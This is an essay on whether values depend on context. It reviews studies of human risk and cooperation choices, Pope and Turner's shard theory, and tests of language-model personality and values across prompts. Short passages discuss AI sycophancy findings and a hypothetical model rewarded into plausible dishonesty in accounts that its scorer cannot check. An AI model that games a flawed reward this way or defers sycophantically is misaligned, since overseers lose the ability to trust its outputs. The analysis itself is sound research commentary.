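The ten correlations between kinds of insurance average 0.27, close to the 0.23 that Hartshorne and May found between tests of honesty. The five correlations between insurance and retirement funds average 0.04. People who were cautious about dental bills were also somewhat cautious about losing their wages, but these choices barely predicted how they invested for retirement.

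Health seems to explain little of the agreement between insurance choices. A sick employee has reason to buy more of every kind of cover, whatever their attitude to risk, but the correlations hardly fell when Einav and colleagues controlled for predicted and actual claims. They also point out that an employee's other insurance choices predicted a given choice about four times as well as a rich set of demographic variables did, so correlations that look small can be large compared with those for other predictors.

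Limited menus of options lower the correlations. Employees had only three levels of disability cover, and about two-thirds took the highest, which hides any differences in their willingness to bear risk. When the researchers treated each choice as a rough measure of that underlying willingness, the correlation between health and drug cover rose from 0.40 to 0.55, and the correlation between the two disability choices rose from 0.59 to 0.77. The correlations with retirement funds stayed at 0.07 or below.

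I doubt the retirement result mainly reflects values. An employee may have savings elsewhere, or a spouse with a safe pension, and the records don't show either. Investing also takes knowledge that choosing dental cover doesn't, and the link between investment and insurance choices was stronger among older, better-paid and more financially sophisticated employees. It's less likely that employees had simply left old choices unchanged, because the results looked similar among new hires.

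The researchers also estimated that just over 30 per cent of employees made six choices that a common ranking of risk aversion could explain. Matching on all six is a strict standard. If every employee had perfectly stable preferences but each choice had an 18 per cent chance of going wrong through carelessness or confusion, only about 30 per cent would pass (0.82⁶). The comparison is lenient in one respect, though, because it allowed the general level of caution to differ freely from one decision to the next. Everyone at Alcoa could have been twice as cautious about health as about retirement without lowering the figure.

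Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) later compared choices with different stakes by adding two about liability cover, where losses can be very large, to three about property. Households kept their rank across choices with stakes of the same magnitude, even when what was insured changed, but not across choices with stakes of very different magnitudes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. The stable ranking at similar stakes is weak evidence against the idea that preferences are tied to contexts, at least for contexts as alike as a household's insurance policies.

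### Thirty-nine ways to measure risk-taking

In the laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same odds and stakes. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two were questionnaire scales about people's willingness to take risks, for instance with their health or money. Nine came from behavioural tasks, most of them for real money, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. The other eight were self-reports of how often people did risky things such as smoking, gambling or taking drugs.

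| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires with questionnaires | 0.20 |
| Reported activities with reported activities | 0.18 |
| Tasks with tasks | 0.08 |
| Questionnaires with reported activities | 0.13 |
| Questionnaires with tasks | 0.06 |
| Tasks with reported activities | 0.03 |

People's rank on one task barely predicted their rank on another. When Frey and colleagues averaged each person's ranks across the tasks, the averages varied only slightly more than they would have if the ranks had been random.

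They did find a general factor of risk preference, but it came from what people said about themselves and extended to some of the activities they reported. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which reused these data, reports that the general factor accounted for 61 per cent of the variation that the statistical model explained. Seven narrower factors, for areas such as health, money and traffic, accounted for the rest. Among the 109 people who returned after six months, the general factor had a retest reliability of 0.85.

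*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the newest and largest check, combining 358 measures from 57 samples with 579,114 respondents. It again found low agreement between measures. Its estimates of reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, were 0.61 for questionnaires about willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reported activities and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks.

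If the Basel and Berlin results are corrected for noise in the usual way, using those reliabilities, the average correlation between tasks rises to 0.08/0.25, or 0.32, and the one between questionnaires to 0.20/0.61, or 0.33. So the tasks may have as much in common as the questionnaires do, but with much more noise. The correction is rough because the reliabilities come from other samples. Most of the questionnaires in the meta-analysis also had a single item, so it probably overcorrects for the longer ones that Frey and colleagues used.

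But noise explains only part of the gap between what people say and what they choose. The same correction raises the correlation between questionnaires and tasks from 0.06 to only about 0.15, so the two seem to measure largely different things.

### Games with a stranger's money

Cooperation is closer to the moral values in the argument about AI, and the choice data on it look more favourable to a general disposition. Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand (2014) collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people in economic games. Those who paid to benefit others in one game tended to do so in other games, and the correlations were just as strong between decisions made about four months apart. Cooperation in the games also correlated with people's reports of cooperating elsewhere and with a measure of cooperation that took real effort. It did not correlate with willingness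 to punish people who broke norms, so the disposition has limits.

Games set the monetary cost of kindness exactly, which almost no survey or field record does, but the cost differs between games. In a typical *public goods game*, four players each decide how much to put in a pot, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player who puts in £1 gets 50p back, so the contribution costs that player 50p and gives the other three £1.50 between them. In a *dictator game*, one player decides how much to hand to a stranger, so giving £1 costs £1.

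A player might value each pound that goes to someone else at half a pound of their own. In the public goods game, the others' £1.50 is worth 75p to this player, which is more than the 50p it costs, so they put in everything. In the dictator game, the stranger's £1 is worth only 50p to them and costs £1, so they give nothing. Like Agent A, this player has one fixed weight but behaves differently in the two games. Correlations between games therefore understate how stable people's concern for others is, unless the analyst accounts for the different costs of giving. Behaviour also depends on expectations, because many people contribute to a pot only if they think the others will.

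Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög replicated the main result in 2017 with more than 7,000 people from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. It is less certain that the disposition extends beyond games. Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez compared people's choices in several games with the same people's social behaviour in the field and in their past, and the choices in the games explained both poorly. People who share money with an anonymous stranger in one game tend to share it in the next, but those choices may be a poor guide to whether they would help a colleague.

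### Why surveys and choices disagree

According to surveys, people have priorities that last for years and a general attitude to risk. Many of the choices people make look much less orderly, and someone could cite either kind of evidence as the truth about their values.

Social desirability could make the surveys look too consistent. If some people like to appear daring more than others do, they will claim to be daring on every questionnaire, and their answers will agree regardless of how they behave. The correlation between questionnaires and reported activities doesn't rule this out, because people reported their own activities too. Surveys also have a legitimate advantage over tasks, because a question such as "Are you generally willing to take risks?" prompts people to average over their own lives, while a task measures what they do on one occasion.

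Noise makes choices look less consistent than the values behind them, and it can also make those values look different from what they are. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis of 30 studies, points out that most risk tasks often misclassify random choices as a taste for risk. Someone who misunderstands one task and grasps the next will appear bold in the first and careful in the second. Repeating each task would expose this, but the Alcoa employees made each insurance choice only once, so we can't tell from their records whether a choice was a mistake or reflected a lasting attitude to one kind of risk.

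Unobserved circumstances are harder to deal with, because they can also be stable. An employee whose spouse has a secure pension will invest boldly and insure cautiously every year, so even perfectly repeated choices would look like two attitudes to risk when the employee may have only one. Consistent behavior can also be mistaken for evidence of what a person values. In the 2025 meta-analysis, reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, the highest of any activity, but many smokers keep smoking because they are addicted, however much they value their health.

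The evidence that people's values depend on context is therefore weaker than the evidence that their behaviour does. The adolescents in Daniel and colleagues' study reported different priorities in different parts of their lives, which I take as some evidence that values do vary. In the insurance and game data, preferences carry over partly between similar decisions, but much of the variation is left unexplained and could reflect values, beliefs, noise or unrecorded costs. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to offer the same people repeated choices between honesty and money, varying the amount of money, in settings as different as a family and a workplace.

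## The theory that reinforcement ties values to contexts

We can't learn from surveys and insurance records why people's values vary with context, if they do. Shard theory proposes a cause. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), set it out in an online essay in 2022. They think people start life with a few crude reward circuits rather than an elaborate set of values, and that values develop from what those circuits reward. In their view, each value has the most influence in circumstances like those in which it formed.

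Pope and Turner study people to learn how to give AI systems good values. In a 2023 interview for AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Pope compared the task to copying a painting. A camera reproduces everything we know how to measure. A second painter is less exact but may also reproduce things nobody thought to specify, such as the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint. Pope would like AI systems to form values by the process that forms ours, because this may likewise reproduce aspects of our values that we haven't thought to specify. His plan works only if we understand the human process correctly.

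### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume the following:

1. *The brain learns most of its detailed wiring.* Genes lay out the large-scale structure, but the local connections in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, start out largely random.
2. *The brain learns by prediction.* It constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, and adjusts itself when it is wrong. This builds up a model of the world.
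3. *The brain learns by reinforcement.* Genes do specify some reward circuits, which respond to simple things such as sugar on the tongue. After a reward, the thoughts that led to it become more likely in similar contexts.

The claim that people learn their values rests mainly on the first assumption. Each brain forms its own idea of death, probably in a place that genes couldn't specify in advance, so Pope and Turner infer that genes can't specify a circuit that finds this idea and attaches fear to it. Turner later wrote that the rest of the theory could still hold if the first assumption were false, but that he would then suspect evolution had found other ways to give people values, and would put less weight on the essay's account.

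In shard theory, "context" means the inputs that a circuit receives from the rest of the brain, not the situation outside. Two people in the same room can therefore be in different contexts, and a boy who thinks he is being mocked may be in much the same context at school and on the bus. Mischel and Shoda similarly sorted situations at the summer camp by what mattered to the children. The definition is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test on people, because researchers can observe the situation but not the circuit's inputs.

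### A baby learns to want juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a hungry baby who happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip from it. The sugar sets off a reward circuit, and her brain strengthens the computations that led to the sip. Working out which computations to strengthen is called *credit assignment*. At first the baby learns only a reflex to reach for a pouch in front of her, and juice behind her doesn't affect what she does.

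Through prediction, she gradually builds a rough model of the room, including things she can't see. One day she has some sense that there is juice behind her and happens to turn round. Seeing the pouch triggers the old reflex, and she gets the juice. The reward now also strengthens her tendency to turn round when she believes juice is behind her. After many such episodes, a set of beliefs and actions steers her towards juice. Pope and Turner call this set a juice shard.

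The reward strengthens only what was active, and the baby was thinking about juice rather than her reward circuit, so she doesn't learn to value the circuit's activity for its own sake. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most adults don't want electrodes in the reward centres of their brains, though they know it might be very pleasant. The explanation can't be complete, since many people do pursue drugs and other shortcuts to reward.

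According to the theory, social values grow in the same way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the essay, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the thoughts that led to the joke become stronger, and over time the person comes to care about the friendship.

Often more than one shard is active. A baby might turn towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice, and reach neither. Reinforcement should discourage this and favour settling on one plan. Pope and Turner describe the process as bidding, in which each active shard makes some plans more likely and others less. They compare most shards to a bacterium or a thermostat, although the word "bidding" suggests something more like a person. A juice shard might influence a plan merely by bringing up a memory of juice, because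 doing so led to juice in the past.

One shard can also keep another inactive. Someone who wants to be healthy may walk home by a route that avoids the sweet shop, so the sight of it doesn't trigger their desire for sweets.

Critics have complained that the theory begins with reflexes and ends with something like negotiating agents, but leaves out the stage in between. Turner agreed that there is "a substantial gap". The gap matters because if a person's shards settled into fixed trade-offs between aims, that person's values would no longer be context-bound, even if they had been in childhood.

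### Why the context of a reward should matter

Pope and Turner think it plain that a shard is most active in the contexts where reinforcement built it. They give no formula, but a simple model shows the reasoning. Suppose a circuit makes a child more inclined to own up when she has done something wrong. Its strength is the sum

*a* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is 1 if an input is active and 0 if it is not, and each *w* is the strength of that input's connection. A reward adds one unit to the connection of every active input.

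A child breaks a vase, and her mother praises her for admitting it. Four inputs are active: "someone is asking", "I did it", "my mother is here" and "I am at home". The praise adds four units to her inclination to own up in that context. When a teacher asks about a broken window, only the first two inputs are active, so the praise at home also makes her more inclined to own up at school, but by two units, half as much.

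The long-run result depends on the pattern of rewards. Suppose every setting activates one input of its own and one input common to all settings. The table shows the result of one reward or punishment in each setting. A punishment subtracts one unit from each active connection.

| History | Where honesty earned a reward | Where it earned a punishment | In a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in one setting | 2 | – | 1 |
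| Reward in nine settings | 10 | – | 9 |
| Reward in five, punishment in five | 1 | −1 | 0 |

After a behavior has been rewarded in *n* settings, the inclination toward it in a new setting is *n*/(*n* + 1) as strong as in a familiar one. A child who has been praised for honesty in nine kinds of place will be nearly as honest in a tenth. If half the places punish honesty, the effects of reward and punishment on the common input cancel out, and only local habits remain. The same learning rule can therefore produce either a broad value or a context-bound one, so we can't tell which kind a value is just from knowing that it came from reinforcement.

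The result also depends on how the learner represents the world. If the child had thought of both incidents mainly as occasions to be honest, more of her inputs would have overlapped and the effect of the praise would have spread further. Pope and Turner don't say how to measure the similarity of two contexts, so the theory can't predict how far a given reward's effect should spread.

### Pigeons, tones and colours

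Psychologists who study conditioning, the learning of associations with rewards and punishments, have long worked on this question. They say a behaviour is under *stimulus control* when it depends on whether some cue is present. In 1956, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish reported on pigeons that had earned food by pecking a key lit in one colour. The further the key's colour was then changed from the original, the less the birds pecked. Pope and Turner expect this pattern.

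Jenkins and Harrison got a different result in 1960. They rewarded some pigeons for pecking while a tone sounded all the time, and these birds later pecked at about the same rate whatever the pitch. Other pigeons heard the tone go on and off, and got food for pecking only when it was on. They later pecked most at the original pitch and much less at others. So a cue can be present at every reward without the behaviour coming to depend on it. In this experiment, pecking came to depend on the tone's pitch only in the birds that also went unrewarded when the tone was off.

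These results are evidence against the simplest version of the theory, including the model above, in which every active input gains strength. They suggest that a child who is always rewarded for honesty at home won't necessarily learn to be honest only at home. She is more likely to learn this if honesty is rewarded at home but has bad consequences for her elsewhere.

Pecking experiments also measure a pigeon's behaviour rather than its values. The bird may want food equally at all times but have learned when pecking produces it. Shard theory goes further than stimulus control by claiming that reinforcement shapes what an agent pursues, and these experiments don't test that claim.

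Shard theory is closer to Mischel and Shoda's cognitive-affective processing system. In both, a situation affects behaviour through the thoughts it brings up, and different parts of a lasting network become active at different times. But Mischel and Shoda trace the network's links to genes and temperament as well as social learning, and can explain a change in behaviour by a change in skills, feelings or expectations, as well as in values. Shard theory makes a narrower claim about where the links come from, and treats values themselves as the parts that switch on and off.

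Shard theory can blur the distinction between failing to notice that someone needs help and noticing but caring less than usual. A seminary student who hurries past a groaning man may be doing either, and the theory could describe both as a concern for others that failed to activate because the relevant inputs were missing. The distinction still matters, because telling the student that the man needs help would be enough to fix the first problem but not the second.

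### Nearby strangers and men in authority

Pope and Turner support their theory with facts about people that it seems to explain. One comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount of money to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that we got most of our rewards for helping children face to face, perhaps when a child smiled at us, so seeing a child activates our concern more strongly than only knowing that the child exists.

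This may be right, but the two cases differ in other ways. A person at the pond can see that the child needs help, that nobody else is coming and that wading in will work. A donor has to trust a charity and knows that millions of others could give. Someone who cares equally about both children could therefore reasonably act differently in the two cases. To isolate the effect Pope and Turner propose, an experimenter would need to keep the sacrifice, the chance of success and the number of possible helpers the same, and change only whether the helper can see the child.

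Evolution could also explain even a clean result, since our ancestors lived in small groups and had little chance to help distant strangers. Pope and Turner reject this account because they doubt that genes could specify such a bias. A better test would study people with unusual histories. Shard theory implies that someone who grew up being thanked for helping strangers by letter should care more than most about people they never see.

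Pope and Turner also apply the theory to Milgram's obedience experiments. Parents and teachers reward children for doing as they are told, so most adults should have a shard for obedience that an authority figure activates. Pope and Turner concede that they couldn't have predicted how many people would obey, but maintain that the theory explains why people obey so readily in the laboratory and not in most of daily life.

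Some of Milgram's variations fit this theory well, such as the drop in obedience when the experimenter left the room, though they are also compatible with fixed values. The theory also seems able to accommodate results that appear to contradict it. Pope and Turner list the experiment's official appearance among the features that activated obedience. When Milgram moved the experiment to a dingy office, obedience fell from 65 to 47.5 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A shard theorist can explain this by saying that the experimenter's manner was what mattered, but could also have explained a collapse in obedience by saying that an office looks less like a school than Yale does.

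### What would count against the theory

Pope and Turner saw the danger of a theory that explains everything, and they give an example of a claim that shard theory rejects. Suppose someone claims that people become timid among tall sunflowers and are then easier to sell things to. Shard theory could explain this only if rewards had taught people to be timid near sunflowers. People have probably had pleasant experiences with sunflowers, but it's hard to think of any that rewarded timidity, so the theory implies that the effect doesn't exist.

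The example shows that the theory has some content, but it is an easy case because Pope and Turner made the claim up and nobody believes it. A harder case is the odd effect of finding a dime on helping, which looked real for a few years. A shard theorist could have explained it by suggesting that small windfalls in childhood came with cheerful company in which sharing earned smiles, but the effect did not hold up, so there was nothing to explain.

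To rule out such stories, we need to know the history of rewards before we look at the behaviour. We almost never know it for people, and Hartshorne and May didn't know it for the children they studied. A researcher could follow families closely enough to record when parents praise or punish honesty, and later test the children in settings that resemble those occasions to different degrees. If the children were no more honest in the similar settings than in the others, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

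The theory is easier to test on AI systems than on people because developers can keep a complete record of the rewards. They can also train a second system with a different pattern of rewards and compare the two, which nobody can do with a child.

### The objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in 2022 that shard theory leaves genes too small a role. Researchers estimate the influence of genes largely by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes on which people differ. Let *h*² be the share of the differences between people that is due to genes, and *c*² the share due to the home that twins have in common. If genetic effects simply add up and both kinds of twin have equally similar surroundings, the correlations between twins should be

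*r*(identical) = *h*² + *c*²

*r*(fraternal) = *h*²/2 + *c*²

*Heritability*, or *h*², is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins correlate at 0.50 on some value and fraternal twins at 0.25, heritability is 0.50 and the shared home accounts for none of the variation.

Real figures are often close to these. Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined studies of 17,804 traits in 2015 and found an average heritability of 0.49, while growing up in the same home usually had little effect. Geoffrey Miller cites heritability estimates of about 40 per cent for political values, and evidence that genes also influence religious belief, concern for others and attitudes to dishonesty. He adds that many traits become more heritable with age. He thinks shard theory implies the opposite, because it holds that genes set up a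 few reward circuits before birth and values then develop through experience.

Turner replied that a trait can be heritable without genes specifying it directly. Mathematical ability is heritable, but it's unlikely that genes contain any mathematics. They might affect how readily certain parts of the brain learn. Pope said he expected genes to account for about half of the differences between people in a typical trait, including values. He added that reward circuits probably vary from person to person. A child who finds praise unusually rewarding will learn more from it. These circuits keep working for life, so their effects could build up and make heritability rise with age.

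Shard theory can be true even if values are heritable, because it is about how each person comes to have values at all, while heritability is about why people differ. If every parent in a town rewarded honesty equally, those rewards could teach all the children to be honest but would explain none of the differences between them.

The weak effect of the shared home is harder for shard theory to explain. Parents differ in what they reward, and children who grow up together should share many of those rewards. If rewards at home build lasting values, siblings should resemble each other more than their genes alone would make them. A shard theorist can reply that parents treat each child differently or that friends matter more, but either reply makes the reward history harder to observe and the theory harder to check.

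The twin studies provide no direct evidence on whether values depend on context. They usually measure a value once, in general terms, as most surveys do. A strong concern for honesty at home and a weak one at work could both be highly heritable. Heritability matters more for the comparison with AI. If people's values depend heavily on inherited reward circuits and learning tendencies, developers who copy only the learning process may produce different values.

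### Reasoning across contexts

Another critic, Bose, argues that shard theory describes only one kind of learning. Rewards do make certain things catch our attention, and we may reach for a juice box without thinking. But we can also direct our attention according to a goal, and we stop when we remember that the juice belongs to a colleague or that we are on a diet. Bose thinks that conscious thought like this connects experiences from different settings and makes values less tied to any of them. People also acquire many long-term aims by imitation and from what others tell them, without needing a reward in each setting.

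A person who adopts the rule "never take what isn't mine" can apply it on the first day in a new job. In the model above, the rule is a common input, active wherever the person thinks of it. Bose admits that reasoning often fails to control behavior, for example when people try to diet. The objection therefore implies that values are less tied to contexts than the theory claims, but still vary between them.

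Shard theorists can answer that reinforcement also built reasoning, and that a concern for health can shape plans about where to walk. In his AXRP interview, Pope also gave social pressure a large role. He thinks people give each other feedback on which preferences to have, and come to endorse some of their own more than others. Most of us want to remain good people, but wouldn't mind coming to prefer a different programming language. These processes should push people towards consistency. But once the theory includes them, it no longer implies that adults' values are strongly tied to contexts. It implies only that values start that way, and that how much this changes depends on how much reflection and social pressure a person has been through.

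### An old idea under new names

Several readers have said that the best parts of shard theory were already known. One reviewer thought that most of its claims were at least approximately true, but that almost none of the true ones were original. Much of the theory had already appeared in research that treats the brain as a predictor and in theories that divide the mind into many agents, such as Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. The reviewer also thought that most of the new claims were confused, including the claim about what genes can't specify, and that the new vocabulary made the older research harder to find.

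Turner denied that he had merely renamed the common view of neural networks as collections of rules of thumb. He was interested in how simple rules combine to produce intelligence, and in the order in which the rules form.

The complaint about originality doesn't make the theory less likely to be true. One reader found it reassuring that neuroscientists describe the lamprey, a primitive fish, in very similar terms. Parts of its brain send competing signals to flee, feed or mate, and another part lets the strongest through. If Pope and Turner reached their theory independently, the agreement is some evidence for it, at least as an account of how animals choose between actions.

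But shard theorists would need to explain some results in the older literature, such as the pigeons that ignored the pitch of a constant tone. Situationists in the 1960s held an earlier version of the idea, that rewards tie behaviour to the settings where people earn them. Over the following decades, researchers found lasting differences between people and stable patterns within each person, but they could not show how much of either came from reinforcement.

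### From people to language models

Pope argues that the theory applies to AI because people and AI systems learn in basically the same way. As evidence, he said in the interview that brains and language models both get most of their abilities from prediction, with a little reinforcement to direct them. He also noted that people receive rewards throughout their lives, while language models mostly receive theirs after they have learned to predict text. Since the interview, developers have come to use much more reinforcement, especially for programming and other tasks that a computer can check.

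Even if the two processes are alike in outline, their details differ in ways that the simple model suggests are important.

A baby has hardly any concepts when her first rewards arrive, so those rewards can strengthen only shallow reflexes. By the time a language model gets its first reward, it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and has some representation of honesty that applies to courtrooms, marriages and tax returns. Rewarding one honest answer can strengthen connections from that general idea and so affect behaviour in many contexts. This is one reason to expect a model's values to be less context-bound than a child's.

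The text also has an effect in the other direction. A model must be able to continue a swindler's letter as fluently as a judge's ruling to predict the text well. Before any further training, how honestly the model writes depends almost entirely on whose writing it seems to be continuing. If later training only partly overrides this, a context that resembles a swindler's letter could make the model write dishonestly again. Which effect is larger will depend on how thorough the later training is.

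Some critics think people absorb most of their abstract values from language and from the demands of living in groups, with innate rewards as a foundation. If so, language models resemble people more closely than the juice example suggests, but reinforcement is less important in both.

**Training towards one character.** Developers may choose a character for a model and reward it for showing that character across many kinds of conversation. Parents have less control over a child, who is also rewarded by teachers, friends and strangers. Consistent rewards strengthen what the contexts have in common, as in the second row of the table above, so this training should make the model's values depend less on context.

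Rewarding honesty across settings makes it general only if the rewards are consistent. Suppose the program that scores a model catches false answers to customers but can't tell when the accounts are false. The model then earns rewards for honesty with customers and for plausible dishonesty in the accounts. The same kind of contrast taught Jenkins and Harrison's second group of pigeons to peck according to the tone, and it should make the model's values more context-bound, even though the developers meant to reward honesty everywhere.

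**The range of contexts.** A model in training can encounter more subjects and more kinds of people in a week than a person does in a lifetime. Under the *n*/(*n* + 1) rule, variety in the rewarded contexts should make its values apply more broadly. But developers can reward a model only in contexts they have thought of and can score, and they may then use it for jobs that last for days or involve other AI systems. People usually keep receiving praise and blame when they move to a new setting. Many models stop learning once training ends, so a value that fails to carry over to a new setting will keep failing there until someone retrains the model. We should therefore expect models' values to vary less than people's among familiar contexts, but more between familiar and unfamiliar ones.

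A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, which removes one pressure towards consistent values. A woman who is honest with her family and lies at work remembers both, and may feel uncomfortable enough to change. A copy that handles customers usually has no information about what another copy did with the accounts. Unless developers compare the records and retrain the model, the two can go on acting on different priorities indefinitely. Copying doesn't itself make values more or less tied to context, because it doesn't change the connections in the network.

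Running many copies of a model also means that it encounters rare contexts often. Suppose a model is dishonest only in a combination of circumstances that arises once in a million conversations. A person with the same flaw would probably never show it, but a model that has ten million conversations a day would show it about ten times a day.

Some of these differences make context-dependent values more likely and others make them less likely, and shard theory doesn't quantify their effects. A shard theorist in 2022 could have predicted either that language models would be honest in some contexts and not in others, or that broad concepts and consistent rewards would make them honest nearly everywhere. Evidence from people can't settle which prediction is better, because no group of people has learned the way these models do.

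### Where Pope and Turner have moved

Pope's account of values had shifted somewhat by his 2023 AXRP interview. The 2022 essay attributed the model of the world to prediction and values to reward. In the interview, he said that people have values both in which plans come to mind and in how they rank those plans. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion throwing her body clear, though both would get her out. He called this tendency a prior, meaning what someone expects before seeing further evidence. On this view, prediction as well as reward can shape values, which makes the theory fit language models better but weakens the claim that values are tied to the contexts in which they earned rewards.

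Turner has kept the central idea but stopped developing the theory in essays. He later said he had struggled to convey his intuitions and was tired of hearing that everyone already knew them. He also thought further theory mattered less until he had confirmed some of its basic assumptions, especially that real systems develop several shards for different situations. He turned to experiments instead, and believes he found such shards in a small network trained to solve mazes.

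## Tests that put a language model in different contexts

A researcher can test how a language model responds to context by keeping the model unchanged, putting different text before the same question and comparing the answers. The model normally has no memory of earlier conversations, so its answers in one can't influence its answers in the next. Many of these tests borrow questionnaires from personality psychology, which raises the old question of how well self-reports predict behaviour.

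### What models report and what they do

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models a questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-control. The models ranged from a small version of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In text versions of psychological tasks, the models also chose how many cards to turn over in a gambling game, matched the names of social groups with good or bad words, and rated their confidence in factual answers twice. They also answered moral dilemmas before and after learning that the user disagreed, which tests *sycophancy*, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion.

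About 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the direction that psychologists expect in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. If the questionnaires had no relation to behaviour, we'd expect only about 5 per cent of the links to be significant. So the models' scores may be related to their behaviour, but not in the way that people's scores are. The largest Qwen model did best, with 82 per cent of its links in the human direction, and was the only model clearly above chance.

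Telling a model to be agreeable changed its self-report far more than its behaviour. In one analysis, each standard deviation increase in agreeableness on a self-report questionnaire multiplied the odds that a run had used the agreeable persona by *e*^3.95, or about 52. The same increase in sycophancy, meaning how often the model gave way to users, multiplied those odds by only 1.03.

This is weaker evidence against lasting traits than it may seem. The personality coefficient in human research is calculated across different people, but in much of their analysis Han and colleagues compare runs of a single model that differ only in the randomness of its output and in its standing instructions. That is like testing whether a person gives in to others more on days when he describes himself as more agreeable. Broad traits also predict specific acts poorly in people, so the questionnaires may have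 been the wrong ones.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested that possibility on 11 models. Besides the Big Five, they used questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which ask about one specific act, such as whether the model intends to turn cards carefully in this game. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47. Each model went through about 54 conditions per task. The questions described one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and the model did the task either later in the same conversation or in a new one.

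| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, whether or not the questionnaire was still in the conversation. Answers to the specific questions predicted sycophancy well, but only while the questions were still in the conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked about a policy tended to adopt it without being told to. In a new conversation, the self-reports stayed fairly similar but the behaviour changed. For the large Qwen model, sycophancy with the questionnaire present and sycophancy without it had a correlation of −0.96, so the conditions that made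 the model most sycophantic with the questionnaire made it least sycophantic without it.

The figures for honesty look better, but they measure whether a model's confidence is reliable, not whether it will deceive someone when deception is advantageous. With all tasks combined, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between self-report and behaviour across conversations.

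Kocielnik and colleagues describe the agreement within a conversation as human-level, based on an average correlation of 0.40. That average excludes the implicit bias task, in which models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. The researchers had theoretical reasons to expect this reversal, but including the task lowers the average to 0.25. The human benchmark also compares people with one another, whereas these correlations compare runs of one model.

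### Questionnaires in described settings

In *PTCBench* (2026), Yu, Ma and colleagues told models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had been through one of six life events, such as marriage or losing a job. The researchers gave the models a Big Five questionnaire and compared the scores with those from a neutral prompt. Telling GPT-4o-mini that it had divorced lowered its extraversion score by 10.3 points and raised its neuroticism score by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism score rose by more than 14 points.

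The prompts explicitly told the model to take the described situation into account, so a model told that it has just divorced may be doing what was asked and answering as a recently divorced person would. In support of this reading, GPT-4o-mini averaged 52.5 for extraversion when Yu and colleagues told it to be highly extraverted and 20.9 when they told it to be introverted. If one sentence of instruction can move a score by more than 30 points, a ten-point shift after a described divorce is weak evidence that anything changed except the character the model was describing.

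The software around a model can matter as much as the model. When AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, ran GPT-4o-mini, its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, while the score of GPT-4o-mini on its own typically fell by about two. Since the network was the same, the difference must come from the text and procedures that the framework adds.

The study also claims that models react to life events far more strongly than people do, often by a factor of ten or more. This comparison is hard to trust because the summary table puts the effect of divorce on Claude at 0.071, the smallest of any model, while the text describes Claude's reaction as one of the largest. The study also links unemployment and divorce to worse performance on analytical problems, but then concludes that they tend to improve reasoning.

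Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked about Schwartz's ten values instead of traits. They tested 106 models with 150,000 queries each. Every prompt combined a survey question with a description of someone's circumstances, which varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Each of these four factors had five levels, giving 625 combinations.

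The models' ratings of power, stimulation and hedonism changed most between circumstances, and their ratings of benevolence and universalism hardly changed. Since Schwartz counts honesty and helpfulness as part of benevolence, this is some evidence that the values developers care about most are among the steadiest, at least when a model describes them. It also fits the expectation that consistent rewards across many kinds of conversation produce broad values. But the steadiness may be partly or wholly due to the limits of the rating scale. If a model already rates benevolence near the top, a change in circumstances can't raise the rating much.

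When models reasoned before answering, they became 10 to 14 per cent less responsive to economic conditions, norms and hierarchy, but 13 per cent more responsive to risk.

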